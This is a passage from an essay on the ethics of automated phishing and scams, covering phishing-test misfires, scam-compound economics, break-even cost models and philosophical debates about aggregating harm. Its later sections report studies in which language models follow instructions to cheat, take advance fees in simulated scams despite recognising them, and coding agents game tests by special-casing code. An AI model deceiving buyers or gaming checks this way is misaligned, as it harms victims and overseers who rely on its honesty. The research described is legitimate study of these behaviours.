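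Someone who accepts the duty test would reject the first premise for a different reason. They would say that lying to Marta without her consent is wrong whatever her circumstances, and that lying to her colleagues is equally wrong. An automated test would wrong all of them, and so would a sensitive human tester. But even a strict opponent of lying could agree that lying to Marta about family leave is worse than lying to her about a parking permit. Her circumstances therefore matter on this view too, if the argument is about how badly a campaign treats people rather than whether it is permissible at all.

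### Whether people do hold back

In December 2020, when the pandemic had left many people short of money, the web company GoDaddy sent hundreds of employees a phishing test disguised as the announcement of a $650 holiday bonus. According to the Copper Courier, the email credited them with a "record year" and gave them until that Friday to fill in their details. About 500 people fell for it. GoDaddy apologised, telling reporters that the test had mimicked real attacks but that the company needed to be "more sensitive to our employees", according to CBS News.

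In a similar case on a Sunday in August 2024, staff at the University of California, Santa Cruz, received a phishing test disguised as an emergency notice that an employee had caught Ebola after visiting South Africa. The campus health centre had to issue a denial the same day (UC Santa Cruz, *Phishing email with misleading health information*, 2024). On Monday the university's head of information security apologised and called the content inappropriate, according to the local news outlet Lookout. In a letter to staff, *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity* (2024), vice provost Hughey said the test was based on a real incident but its topic had "caused unnecessary concern".

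Both messages came from security teams that wanted to educate their colleagues, so having well-meaning people in charge does not guarantee restraint. But the second premise is about a human dealing with one target, whereas each team sent the same text to many people without knowing which of them were behind on the rent or had a feverish child at home. In this respect the tests were more like an automated campaign than like Dacko's phone calls.

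A list that banned promising people money they may badly need, and inventing medical emergencies, would have prevented both misfires. An automated system could follow such a list as easily as a person could. Nobody needed to know any particular GoDaddy employee to foresee that a fake bonus would hurt people that winter. Social-Engineer's *The social engineering code of ethics*, an article about applying the code, suggests that the company could have offered a chance to win a $15 gift card instead.

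Some testers would object that real attackers use these pretexts, so a gentler test leaves staff unprepared. Social-Engineer replies that people who fall for a cruel test remember how it felt rather than the lesson. This is plausible, but the company offers no measurements to support it and has a financial interest in the claim because it sells gentler tests.

It also advises testers to put themselves in the employee's shoes, which is harder than it sounds. ITPro's *Ethics of red team security testing questioned in new report* describes research by Tarah Wheeler and Roy Iverson, who found that employees in non-technical areas such as personnel and legal were nine times more likely than security staff to object to receiving a phishing email. A tester who wouldn't mind receiving the email may therefore be wrong to assume the same of most people on the list. The tester has a chance to notice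 this mistake while talking to Marta, but learns of it after a mass email only when complaints arrive.

#### People who notice and press harder

Romance scammers are a more serious problem for the second premise, because they pay close attention to each target. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to learn the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investing experience in the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue.

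Besides money and loneliness, the screening covers how eager targets are for contact, how quickly they reply and whether they warm to the worker. Some workers also learn about personality types and how to provide "emotional value". The syndicates leave the final stage to senior specialists partly because getting the money requires reading emotional cues carefully.

A widow with savings who answers every message within minutes, which suggests she is lonely, would be near the top of such a team's list. Dacko might hear the same loneliness in her voice and spend the call cheering her up.

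The second premise still holds, since it requires only that a human can hold back. But the conclusion compares automation with a conscientious human, and many operators are far from conscientious. The syndicates already use their workers' attention to find people to exploit, so automation would remove very little restraint by the people in charge. Whether a worker might refuse to take part is a separate question.

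Automation might still change who gets hurt. Gressel and colleagues explain the screening of targets by the cost of labour. Building trust takes weeks, so workers save their time for targets who are likely to pay a lot. A wary man with a few hundred pounds is fairly safe today because he isn't worth the effort. If automation made conversation cheap enough, a syndicate would have less reason to leave him alone, and the lonely widow would be no safer than before.

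### Whether a system can hold back

The third premise is too strong, because an operator can tell a system to watch for signs of distress and to stop when it finds them. In the WhatsApp experiment, the researchers screened volunteers for severe distress beforehand, supervised the chats, and had arrangements for referring anyone who needed help. They knew of no one who was harmed. Because there were so few participants, all of them screened, this is better evidence that such precautions are practical than that they would catch someone in trouble. The precautions also relied on people reading the chats, which would be much harder with a hundred thousand targets.

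A system might even do better than a person. It can apply the same rule to its nine-hundredth conversation as to its first, and it doesn't get tired or worry about disappointing a client. A human tester working late on a Friday might not notice that Marta is upset, but a current language model would be unlikely to miss a sentence in which she mentions her mother's death.

It could more easily miss something she leaves unsaid. Marta might write only that she sorted all this out in May and would rather not go through it again. A colleague who knew why she had been away in May would understand at once. A stranger might notice that something was wrong, and a good model might detect it too, but a system built to overcome objections could treat her reply as one more objection. Much depends on which interpretation the operator has set it to prefer when the meaning is unclear.

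A system's own learning can also weaken its stop rule. If an operator lets a system revise its instructions based on click counts, every conversation it ends for a target's sake counts as a failure. Versions that stop less often will score better and gradually replace the others, even if nobody wants this. An operator who anticipates the problem can prevent it fairly easily, by keeping the stop rule outside the part that the system may change or by counting a justified stop as a success.

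A more accurate third premise would be that an automated campaign holds back only where its operator has arranged for it to. The conclusion would then count against campaigns whose operators haven't made good enough arrangements, including practically all criminal ones, but not against automation as such. An employer that runs an automated test with no way of noticing distress has made a choice, and it can't excuse what happens to Marta by pointing out that no one knew about her mother.

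### Skill and regard

Dacko differs from the scam specialists in having regard for the person she is talking to, which means that she treats what she learns as a reason to change or give up what she is doing, even if the test suffers. The difference isn't in the skill of working out how someone feels and what will move them, and the specialists may well be better at that.

GoDaddy's security team may have had the opposite problem, wishing their colleagues well but badly misjudging how they would feel. A model that read the draft might have warned them. But a model's ability to understand emotions would not by itself protect a target whose operator has no regard for her. A system that can detect grief in Marta's emails can treat it as a reason to stop or as a good time to press her, and a single line in its instructions may determine which.

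Some people would say that a machine can't have regard for anyone because it doesn't care about anything. If they are right, but the university's system stops whenever a thoughtful tester would, does Marta still have grounds for complaint?

Marta might say that nobody considered her. A tester who ends a call for her sake has recognised that her grief matters more than the test, and people value that recognition in itself. We would think less of a friend who comforted us only because a rule required it. But the tester is a stranger whom Marta will never meet, and she may not be able to tell whether a person or a rule ended the exchange. She would have good reason to choose an uncaring system that detects her grief every time over a caring tester who notices it nine times out of ten.

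Hospital patients don't complain that an infusion pump has no feelings about them when it cuts out before an overdose. The comparison is imperfect because the pump isn't lying to them. Marta could reasonably think that before a system deceives her, a person should at least decide that deceiving her in particular is worthwhile. She could still make this complaint if the system always stopped when it should, although it seems fairly minor compared with the one she would have if the system never stopped.

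She could also object on privacy grounds. To spare her, the system has to look for signs of grief in everything she writes, and it may keep a record of what it finds. An employer might then have a file showing which of its staff were distressed that spring. A human tester also learns private things, but may record only that the call ended early. The university could configure its system to record equally little.

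It is also unclear how anyone could know that the system stops reliably. Its designers can test it on bereavement, illness and debt, but not on circumstances they haven't thought of. No one can test a human tester on those either, but people have a lifetime's experience of when other people's sympathy tends to fail, and much less experience of when a model's imitation of it does. This gives employers a reason to have someone check a sample of the conversations in which the system did not stop.

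Even if the system stops at the right moment, Marta still believes there is a problem with her leave. For research on susceptibility to social engineering, Mouton and colleagues recommend that the researcher speak to each participant one-to-one afterwards and reassure them that it is only human to fall for such things. An automated system could send Marta an explanation within seconds, but she has just told it about her mother and may not want sympathy from the sender that invented the problem. A phone call from someone on the security team would probably be kinder, if the university has kept someone available to make it.

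## Harm spread across many victims

Until recently, few con artists would have written a personal message to someone like Marta. She has an ordinary salary and no visible wealth, so spending half an hour reading about her would probably have earned them nothing. Whether anyone tries to exploit her grief depends partly on how much work it takes to write to her.

### Who was worth deceiving

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley divides profit-seeking attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. A scalable attack, such as sending everyone the same fake PayPal message, can reach twice as many people for far less than twice the cost. In a non-scalable attack, the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets because each one takes extra effort. Herley's examples of non-scalable attacks include spear phishing and guessing a password from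 the name of someone's dog.

An attacker who has to work on each person individually must choose his targets well, because he earns nothing from the hours he spends on people who don't pay. Suppose one person in 10,000 would fall for a particular trick and be worth robbing, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. He then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among the profitable people as among everyone else. Such signs are rare, so he pursues only a few people who are almost certain to pay, and never contacts most of the others he could have robbed. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley adds that such an attacker needs victims whose wealth is both visible and well above average. By his figures, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so the attacker ignores nearly everyone else.

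The cost of researching each target spared many people who took no precautions. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that a dog's name may get an attacker into an occasional bank account, but that learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Language models have cut that cost sharply. Czybik and colleagues found public information about 4,010 of the university's 7,741 employees, and put the cost of researching and writing an email to each of those 4,010 at about $120 in total. The attack is still strictly non-scalable, because every extra email needs a little more computing. But at about three cents a person, the operator no longer has to choose whom to target, and would spend more effort excluding Marta than emailing her.

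Cheap conversation would give scam compounds less reason to leave poor or wary people alone, and it may also change the stories swindlers tell. Herley argues in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that swindlers tell absurd stories about West African fortunes to put off everyone except the most gullible. The first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long exchange that a person has to conduct, so an absurd story saves the swindler from working on people who would back out before paying. A swindler who automates the replies can tell a believable story and see who answers.

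### What each victim has to be worth

The same paper works out when it pays to attack everyone. The share of people who turn out to be profitable must be larger than C / (G + C), where C is the cost of one attempt and G is the net gain from a success. If 1% of people are profitable, for example, a success has to bring in 99 times the cost of an attempt. In phishing, the profitable share is the click rate multiplied by the share of clicks that lead to a loss. The condition then gives the smallest average loss per victim at which a campaign covers its costs:

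break-even loss = cost per message / (click rate × share of clicks that lead to a loss)

The 1% used here for the last term is an assumption, because nobody has measured it credibly. A machine-written email that costs $0.03 and gets the German employees' 10.0% click rate breaks even at a loss of 0.03 / (0.100 × 0.01), or $30 per victim. The cost of a human-written email is also an assumption. Heiding and colleagues spent about 34 minutes on each target by hand, which would cost roughly $20 at the average US wage. With the German researcher's 24.2% click rate, the break-even loss is 20 / (0.242 × 0.01), or about $8,260 per victim.

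Changing the assumed 1% for both writers would scale both figures by the same factor, so the human would still need about 275 times as much from each victim.

The human figure also combines two mismatched experiments. The 34 minutes come from Heiding's team, while the 24.2% comes from messages that took the German researcher only seven minutes each. Wages matter even more, as the last two rows show. Both rows use the seven minutes, the first at the US average wage of $34.55 an hour and the second at the global average of $2.25 that Heiding and colleagues use for attackers in poorer countries.

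| Who writes the message | Cost per message | Click rate | Break-even loss per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | $0.03 | 10.0% | $30 |
| A person, 34 minutes at the US wage | $20 | 24.2% | $8,260 |
| A person, 7 minutes at the US wage | $4.03 | 24.2% | $1,670 |
| A person, 7 minutes at the global wage | $0.26 | 24.2% | $110 |

Automation costs far less than a well-paid expert, but only modestly less than someone who earns very little. This fits what scam insiders told Gressel and colleagues, that trafficked labour was still cheaper than full automation.

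Czybik and colleagues report slightly inconsistent costs. In their introduction, they give a budget of $150 for 3,310 emails, or 4.5 cents each, but also state a price of about 3 cents. Later in the paper, they list $20 for web searches and roughly $100 for renting a graphics processor, which comes to $120 for 4,010 emails, or just under 3 cents each. Heiding and colleagues put the cost at 5 cents, including a cent for new web domains to replace those that spam filters have started to flag. At 5 cents, the machine would break even at $50 instead of $30, so the discrepancy hardly affects the comparison. None of these figures includes the work of building the system.

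Heiding's team also estimated profits. They assumed that each successful attack brings in $136, an industry estimate, and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a success, the median conversion rate in marketing. They subtracted what the operator could have earned in an ordinary job. On these assumptions, attacks by a human expert in the United States would lose $31 an hour, while automated attacks would make $66. At the global wage, the human expert's attacks would make about $1 an hour and the automated ones $98.

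They summarise this as an increase in profitability of "up to 50×" for large campaigns. That number doesn't follow directly from the hourly figures. In the two cases where the human expert makes any profit, the automated system makes about 36 and 82 times as much.

Developing an automated spear phishing tool would cost an estimated $16,120. At the global wage, it would pay for itself after 2,832, 9,878 or 45,860 targets, depending on whether the conversion rate is high, median or low. These estimates rely on the 54% click rate from volunteers who were expecting the emails. With the German employees' click rate of 10.0% and everything else unchanged, the break-even points rise to about 16,300 targets at the high conversion rate and 69,500 at the median, and at the low rate the operator never recovers the cost. Automated spear phishing may well be profitable on a large scale, but profit isn't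 guaranteed.

Thieves have to move the stolen money as well as write the message. Herley notes that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money and pass it on in an irreversible form. He thought finding mules limited the trade in stolen passwords more than stealing the passwords did. A language model doesn't remove this obstacle, so ten times as many clicks may lead to far fewer than ten times as many losses. Cryptocurrency weakens the obstacle because its payments are hard to reverse. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

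### A weaker method with more victims

The automated emails were individually less effective, but 3,310 of them at a 10.0% click rate give 331 expected clicks (the experiment recorded 330). A con artist who writes 20 messages at a 24.2% click rate can expect about 5. If 1% of clicks lead to a loss, the automated campaign has about three victims, while the con artist would have to send about twenty batches of 20 messages to expect one. Each batch would also cost him $400 at the assumed $20 per message, compared with about $100 for all 3,310 automated emails.

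Scale has a more striking effect on rare, severe harm. Suppose that one target in 10,000 loses a home, attempts suicide or suffers something comparably bad. This figure is invented for the calculation. If p is the risk to each target and the risks are independent, the chance that all N targets escape is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them doesn't is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For 20 targets this is 0.2%. For 100,000 targets it is 99.995%, and the expected number of people severely harmed is ten.

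The true risk is unknown, but there is some evidence from people already deep in a scam. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, most of whom didn't know they were being defrauded, and referred 38 of them for suicide intervention. That is 1% of the victims contacted, and a much smaller share of everyone the scammers had written to. If one target in a thousand loses money (10% of 1%) and one in a hundred of those needs a similar referral, the risk per target is one in 100,000. A campaign with 100,000 targets would then have a 63% chance of at least one such case, and a campaign with a million would almost certainly have one. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different kinds of fraud, and a referral is not a suicide attempt. But even if the risk is lower, the harm becomes nearly certain with enough targets.

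Five thousand con artists with 20 targets each could reach the same 100,000 people and, if the risk per target were equal, together do as much severe harm. Each con artist could truthfully say he had probably ruined nobody, but a single operator who writes to the whole list can't, and he knows this before he starts if he has thought about the numbers at all.

### What official figures can show

The FBI received just over a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses 26% higher than the year before. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, counted about $16 billion in reported fraud losses that year, up about 25%. Its data include reports from other government bodies, so the two totals may overlap. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* quotes an FTC official who attributes the rise partly to more people losing $100,000 or more, and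 says reported losses are a fraction of the real ones. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026), from the campaign site Fraud.org, cites an FTC estimate of $196 billion in losses in a single year, adjusted for unreported fraud.

The share of this that involves AI is much less clear. The FBI labelled 22,364 of its 2025 complaints (about 2%) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total). The true share could be much higher, because the label depends on what victims report, and the FBI notes that many don't realise how much AI may be involved. The label also covers fake celebrity videos and cloned voices, so the figure isn't a count of automated campaigns. And a swindler who used a chatbot to polish his messages might have taken the same money without it. The report gives no AI totals for earlier years. Phishing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, but these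 counts leave out messages that people never recognised as fake.

Fraud losses fall unevenly across victims. Losses average about $1,100 per phishing complaint to the FBI and about $118,500 per investment-fraud complaint. The Office for National Statistics, whose household survey of England and Wales includes fraud not reported to the police, estimates that there were 4.2 million incidents in the year to March 2025. About 3 million of them involved a loss. In 70% of those the victim lost less than £250, and in 1% the victim lost £10,000 or more. Victims got all their money back in 70% of cases.

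From these percentages, roughly 2.1 million incidents with losses of up to £250 cost at most £525 million in total, while about 30,000 with losses of at least £10,000 cost at least £300 million. Many of the small losses must be well under £250 and some of the large ones far above £10,000, so the large losses may add up to more than the small ones. However, the victim had no contact with the offender in 79% of all incidents, so much of this is card fraud and similar crimes rather than social engineering. In its figures for the year to June 2026, the Office for National Statistics still names fraud as an exception to the long-term fall in crime.

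### Adding up small losses

Suppose an automated campaign takes $30 from each of 100,000 people, and a con artist takes $300,000 from one retired woman, which is everything she has. The campaign has taken ten times as much money. Whether it has done more harm depends on whether harms to different people can be added up when judging how bad an action is. Adding them up in this way is called aggregation.

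Adding up dollars is too crude, because most people would hardly notice losing $30, while the woman was living on her savings. Someone who adds up losses in wellbeing may well judge the con artist's crime to be worse. But if small losses count at all in that sum, enough of them must outweigh the woman's loss, and some philosophers deny that any number could.

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagines having enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin, because none of the six stands to lose more than their own life. Similarly, no victim of the automated campaign has lost the whole $3 million that appears in the operator's accounts.

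Most people find the coin toss hard to accept. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon keeps Taurek's focus on individuals but still lets numbers count in some cases. He holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that people can reject a principle only because of what it does to individuals, considered one at a time. He describes Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him means interrupting a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many viewers there are, because no viewer has an objection nearly as strong as Jones's. Numbers matter only between people with comparably serious claims, as in Taurek's drug case, where Scanlon would save the five.

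Alastair Norcross replies that we already let small benefits to many people outweigh lives. A lower speed limit would save lives, but we reject it because it would inconvenience millions of drivers. Scanlon's defenders can answer that each driver accepts a small risk in return for faster travel, but this shifts the argument to how we should judge risks.

The dispute matters most to investigators, who can't pursue every case. On Scanlon's view, they should help the retired woman before any number of people who have each lost $30. That seems right for a single choice, but as a standing policy it would encourage small thefts, because an operator who never took more than $30 from anyone would always be the lowest priority. At the costs calculated above, $30 is about what he needs to break even. Investigators therefore have a reason to pursue such campaigns even if they don't think 100,000 small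 losses are worse than one ruined life. Stopping one operator protects everyone he would have written to next, including people for whom the loss wouldn't be small.

None of this helps the operator defend himself, because he could leave everybody alone, whereas the person with the drug has to leave somebody without it. Each of the 100,000 victims can object to losing $30 through a lie, and only the operator's profit weighs against that objection. Someone who refuses to add up harms can still count the people he has wronged. For losses like these, scale seems to change only the amount of wrongdoing, since every victim has the same complaint.

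Small losses become more serious when they fall on the same person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and the victim feels no difference from any single turn but ends up in agony. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once for every victim. The victims suffer exactly as before, but each of these Harmless Torturers can say that he has made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

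Parfit thinks the torturers are plainly acting wrongly. He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone harms nobody. He also allows that someone's pain can become worse by an amount too small to notice, in which case each torturer does harm his victims.

A pensioner who loses $5 to each of two hundred operators is in a similar position. She is $1,000 poorer, but each operator could say that $5 made no difference to her. Operators do return to the same people. In 2025 the FBI recorded 10,516 complaints about recovery scams, in which swindlers offer to get back money that someone has lost in cryptocurrency. But the comparison fits a single automated campaign less well, because the campaign usually steals from many different people rather than repeatedly from one. If no other operators steal from them, 100,000 people who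 have each lost $30 are all still fairly well off.

### Risk before and after it falls on someone

Severe harm raises a different problem, because nobody knows in advance who will suffer it. At the assumed risk, each of 100,000 targets has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being ruined, and the campaign is almost certain to ruin someone. Philosophers who want to consider people one at a time disagree about whether each target's small risk or the near certainty of ruining someone is what matters.

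On the *ex ante* view, the strength of a person's objection depends on their prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. A small risk of ruin gives each target a fairly weak objection, whether the campaign has 20 targets or 100,000. On the *ex post* view, we should consider the objection of the person who ends up ruined, even though we can't yet identify her. She objects to being ruined, and the fact that this was unlikely to happen to her does little to weaken her objection. Scanlon took roughly the *ex post* view in his 1998 book but later gave it up.

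Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) with examples about vaccines. Suppose a vaccine protects every child in a country from a deadly disease but will almost certainly kill one or two of them. Every parent has good reason to accept it for their own child, so it would be strange to forbid it because we know that some child will die. The *ex post* view has difficulty allowing the vaccine, and it seems to count against air travel and large construction projects too. Its defenders answer that unidentified victims are just as real as identified ones, and that not knowing who will be harmed shouldn't by itself make a policy easier to justify.

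The vaccine is acceptable because it improves every child's prospects, but fraud worsens every target's prospects, so both views condemn the campaign. They differ over how much worse it becomes as it grows. The *ex ante* view has trouble explaining why writing to 100,000 people is so much worse than writing to 20 without adding together people's weak objections, which considering people one at a time was meant to avoid.

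The *ex post* view explains this increase well, because the chance that somebody will have a very serious objection rises from 0.2% to near certainty. But a campaign with a million targets is hardly more likely to ruin someone than one with 100,000, even though on average it ruins a hundred people instead of ten. To say that the larger campaign is worse, we have to count the victims. Scanlon can do so because their losses are equally serious. So someone who denies that small losses add up to a large one can still hold that a bigger campaign is much worse, as long as some of its victims lose a great deal.

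Averages can also hide who is at risk. One in 10,000 might be a fair estimate of each person's risk if the operator knows nothing about the people on his list. But if his automated system has processed the obituary of Marta's mother, it holds evidence that Marta's risk is higher, even if no person looks at the file. If her objection depends on her chance of being harmed, that chance should be estimated from what the system has found out about her rather than from the average, since the operator is using the same research to try to persuade her.

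The same amount of money can also be a small loss to one person and a disaster to another, so sorting a campaign's thefts only by size would not show how much each one harmed its victim. The FBI describes several people who were about to send scammers the money they needed for serious medical treatment, hoping to earn more to pay for it.

### When honest messages lose their credibility

Some of a campaign's harm falls on people who never receive its messages. Suppose a researcher at Marta's university receives 20 genuine conference invitations a year and one fake that she can't tell from the rest. Each invitation is about 95% likely to be real. If cheap spear phishing raises the number of fakes to 20, that likelihood falls to 50%. Even if she never clicks on a fake, she now has to check every invitation or ignore some real ones. If she ignores real ones, the organisers of those conferences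 lose speakers, even though no fraudster contacted them.

Herley thinks one can reasonably argue that attacks sent to everyone, such as spam, do many times more harm to the people who never pay than the attackers gain from those who do.

Protective measures place part of the burden on honest senders. In the Office for National Statistics' survey, 76% of people said they delete suspicious emails without opening them, which is sensible but means that genuine messages that look odd may go unread. Automatic filters make similar mistakes. When Heiding and colleagues asked models to rate how suspicious various emails were, GPT-4o flagged two of 18 legitimate ones, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged none. The fake Ebola notice at Santa Cruz also gave staff another reason to doubt the next real health warning.

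The harm spreads further when the honest sender is a charity. If Marta throws away a genuine letter from the hospice because she has had three fake ones, the hospice loses the fifty pounds she would have given. The person harmed most may be a patient who has never used email. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs consumer protection at the FTC, makes a similar argument about commerce when he describes fraud as undermining "competitive markets built on truthful information".

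Parfit's example of the torturers fits the loss of trust in email much better than it fits theft. No single phishing message detectably changes how much people trust their email, and every operator could use that as an excuse. On Parfit's account the excuse fails, because each operator knowingly adds to a set of messages that together leave everyone worse off. The excuse is even weaker for someone who sends a hundred thousand tailored messages, because he is like a torturer who has pressed the button a hundred thousand times.

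People may have trusted email too much in the past, and some suspicion is useful when it helps them tell fake messages from real ones. But good fakes remove the differences people would look for, leaving them reluctant to believe anyone. How much automated campaigns have contributed to this reluctance is unknown. The closest figure in the Office for National Statistics' survey is that 23% of emotionally affected victims lost confidence or felt vulnerable, but this covers all types of fraud.

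In this respect, scale does change the kind of harm. When a con artist lies to one person, everyone else has almost as much reason to trust their messages as before, but enough lies give everyone less reason to trust them. Spam long ago made emails that begin "Dear customer" less trustworthy. Personal details remained a fairly good sign that the sender knew the recipient or had at least made some effort, but automated tailoring makes that sign less reliable. When the hospice writes to Marta and mentions her mother by name, it may now have to ask her to check that the message is real by ringing a number she already has, and some people in her position won't bother.

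## Who can refuse and who is responsible

Writing personal messages to a hundred thousand people once required a large staff, any of whom could in principle refuse, work slowly or tell somebody. An automated campaign of the same size may need only the few people who set it up.

Suppose each worker independently has a 1% chance of informing on the operation in a given year, a figure invented for this calculation. The chance that at least one does so is about 95% in a division of 300 people (1 − 0.99^300) and about 3% in a team of three.

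Informing only helps if someone acts on the information, though. OHCHR's *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office on scam compounds in South-East Asia, includes survivors' accounts of police taking money from compound managers, and of managers who knew about raids in advance. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators. One worker's refusal achieves even less, because a syndicate can replace the worker.

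Some informants get evidence out. Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil to a scam centre in Myanmar, and he smuggled out records of some 50,000 people he had targeted in one month. He gave the records to the Associated Press, whose investigation appears in ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026).

### Asking people and machines to cheat

The best evidence on whether machines refuse less often than people comes from the 13 experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025). In the basic task, participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported the results. They earned one cent for each one they reported, two cents for each two, and so on. An honest participant would earn 35 cents on average, and one who always reported a six would earn 60.

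In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it. One group of those using a machine wrote a rule for what to report for each roll. A second chose whether to train the machine on honest, partly dishonest or wholly dishonest example reports. A third only set a goal, by turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

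| How participants made their reports | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose the machine's training examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal for the machine | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's discomfort at seeing themselves as dishonest. A participant who cheats by writing a rule has to state that a two should be reported as a six, whereas one using the dial can ask for profit without spelling out the lie. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated by setting a goal cheated as much as they could. Uncertainty about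 what a setting in the middle of the dial would do may explain some of the other cases, but it is unlikely to explain these.

The team then tested whether agents follow such instructions. They had 390 people write instructions in their own words, for a human agent and for a machine, and recruited 975 others to act as the human agents. These agents earned a bonus for following the instructions, so refusing cost them money. When the instructions called for full cheating, 42% of human agents complied, compared with 93% for the language model GPT-4.

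In a second task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. When instructed to declare nothing, 26% of the human agents and 61% of the machine agents complied. The difference was mainly in how the agents responded, since the people who wrote the instructions did not ask machine agents to be much more dishonest than human agents. Their requests showed no clear difference in the die task, and in the tax task they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of income and humans 85.0%.

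Köbis and colleagues also tested guardrails, which were short messages telling the model to behave honestly. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, another described misreporting as dishonest, and the last forbade misreporting outright. The team put each message either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's request. The outright ban worked best at the end of the request, but even that did not usually eliminate cheating. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating on the die task with any of the messages. The three newer models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, were harder to restrain.

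A ban of this kind can help an employer who wants an honest campaign but has given careless instructions. It won't restrain a swindler who writes his own software, because he can leave the ban out.

### How far dice bear on fraud

Other researchers have found that people who cheat on die rolls are more likely to dodge fares, misbehave at school and deceive customers. But the most a participant could expect to gain by lying was 25 cents, at a research team's expense. The human agents might have refused more often if they had been required to read a message from Marta and answer it with another lie, which none of them were, or less often if a month's wages had depended on it. The 42% is a poor estimate of how many people would agree to run a phishing campaign, though the gap between people and machines is large enough to take seriously.

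The models in these experiments are also old. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested ten newer models on a task much closer to fraud. Each model played a Facebook Marketplace seller who offers free patio furniture but asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, or half in advance if the buyer hesitates. This is a common scam in which the furniture never arrives. The same model also played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from credulous to guarded.

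In 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), the buyer paid something in advance. The models differed enormously, as these six show:

| Model (120 conversations each) | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Seller refused or warned the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 4 | 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 29 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 41 | 0 |
| Muse Spark Open | 58 | 1 | 55 |
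| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 88 | 7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

(In the remaining conversations, the buyer left or the two sides settled nothing.)

In 472 conversations, the seller's reasoning or messages showed it had recognised a possible scam, and in 133 of these it took the money anyway. In one such case, Sonnet's reasoning included "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture or van. Squire concludes that the models assessed their own honesty when they should have considered what the buyer could lose.

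These figures don't show how many people would pay, because Squire designed the buyers to be persuadable. The seller's instructions never mentioned a scam, and an honest seller might have written most of them, so a model that took the fee had not necessarily agreed to steal. But the buyer runs the same risk either way, and Opus's usual response of offering payment on delivery protects the buyer without insulting an honest seller.

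Newer models don't consistently refuse more often, and refusal depends a lot on who made the model. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares 44 model versions on coding tasks where an agent could cheat, usually by writing a special case into its code. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80% of episodes, while Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated in 1.7%. GPT-5.5, released in April, cheated every time. A model that behaves well in one setting may also behave badly in another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated on the coding tasks, yet it took the buyer's money in most of Squire's conversations. Similarly, *GuardPhish* (2026) found that several older models were good at recognising requests for phishing material but often wrote it anyway.

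Even a model that often refuses is a different kind of check from a reluctant workforce, because three hundred employees each decide for themselves, while copies of one model are likely to respond in much the same way. If Grok refuses, the operator can try Kimi. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people could choose an agent after seeing its earlier die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

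Machines might still restrain one another. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put coding agents into 420 teams, in which one member posted an honest message, posted a dishonest one or said nothing. The others cheated 62.9% of the time when that member said nothing and 55.7% when it posted an honest message. Most of that drop came from a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the GPT agents cheated every time, whatever their teammate did.

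### Workers who cannot safely refuse

The human agents in the die task could refuse and lose a small bonus, but many human scammers have no such freedom. OHCHR cites an estimate that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam compounds. All 19 survivors its researchers interviewed described suffering or witnessing mistreatment that amounted to torture. A man from Sri Lanka said managers kept people who missed their monthly targets in water containers for hours. A Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to another compound. In 2025, a Chinese court convicted traffickers of killing ten people who had disobeyed or tried to escape.

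Nineteen people who got out and agreed to talk can't represent the whole workforce. Some workers knew beforehand that the job involved fraud, but most of those had not expected detention and violence, and many could not leave once they understood what the work was.

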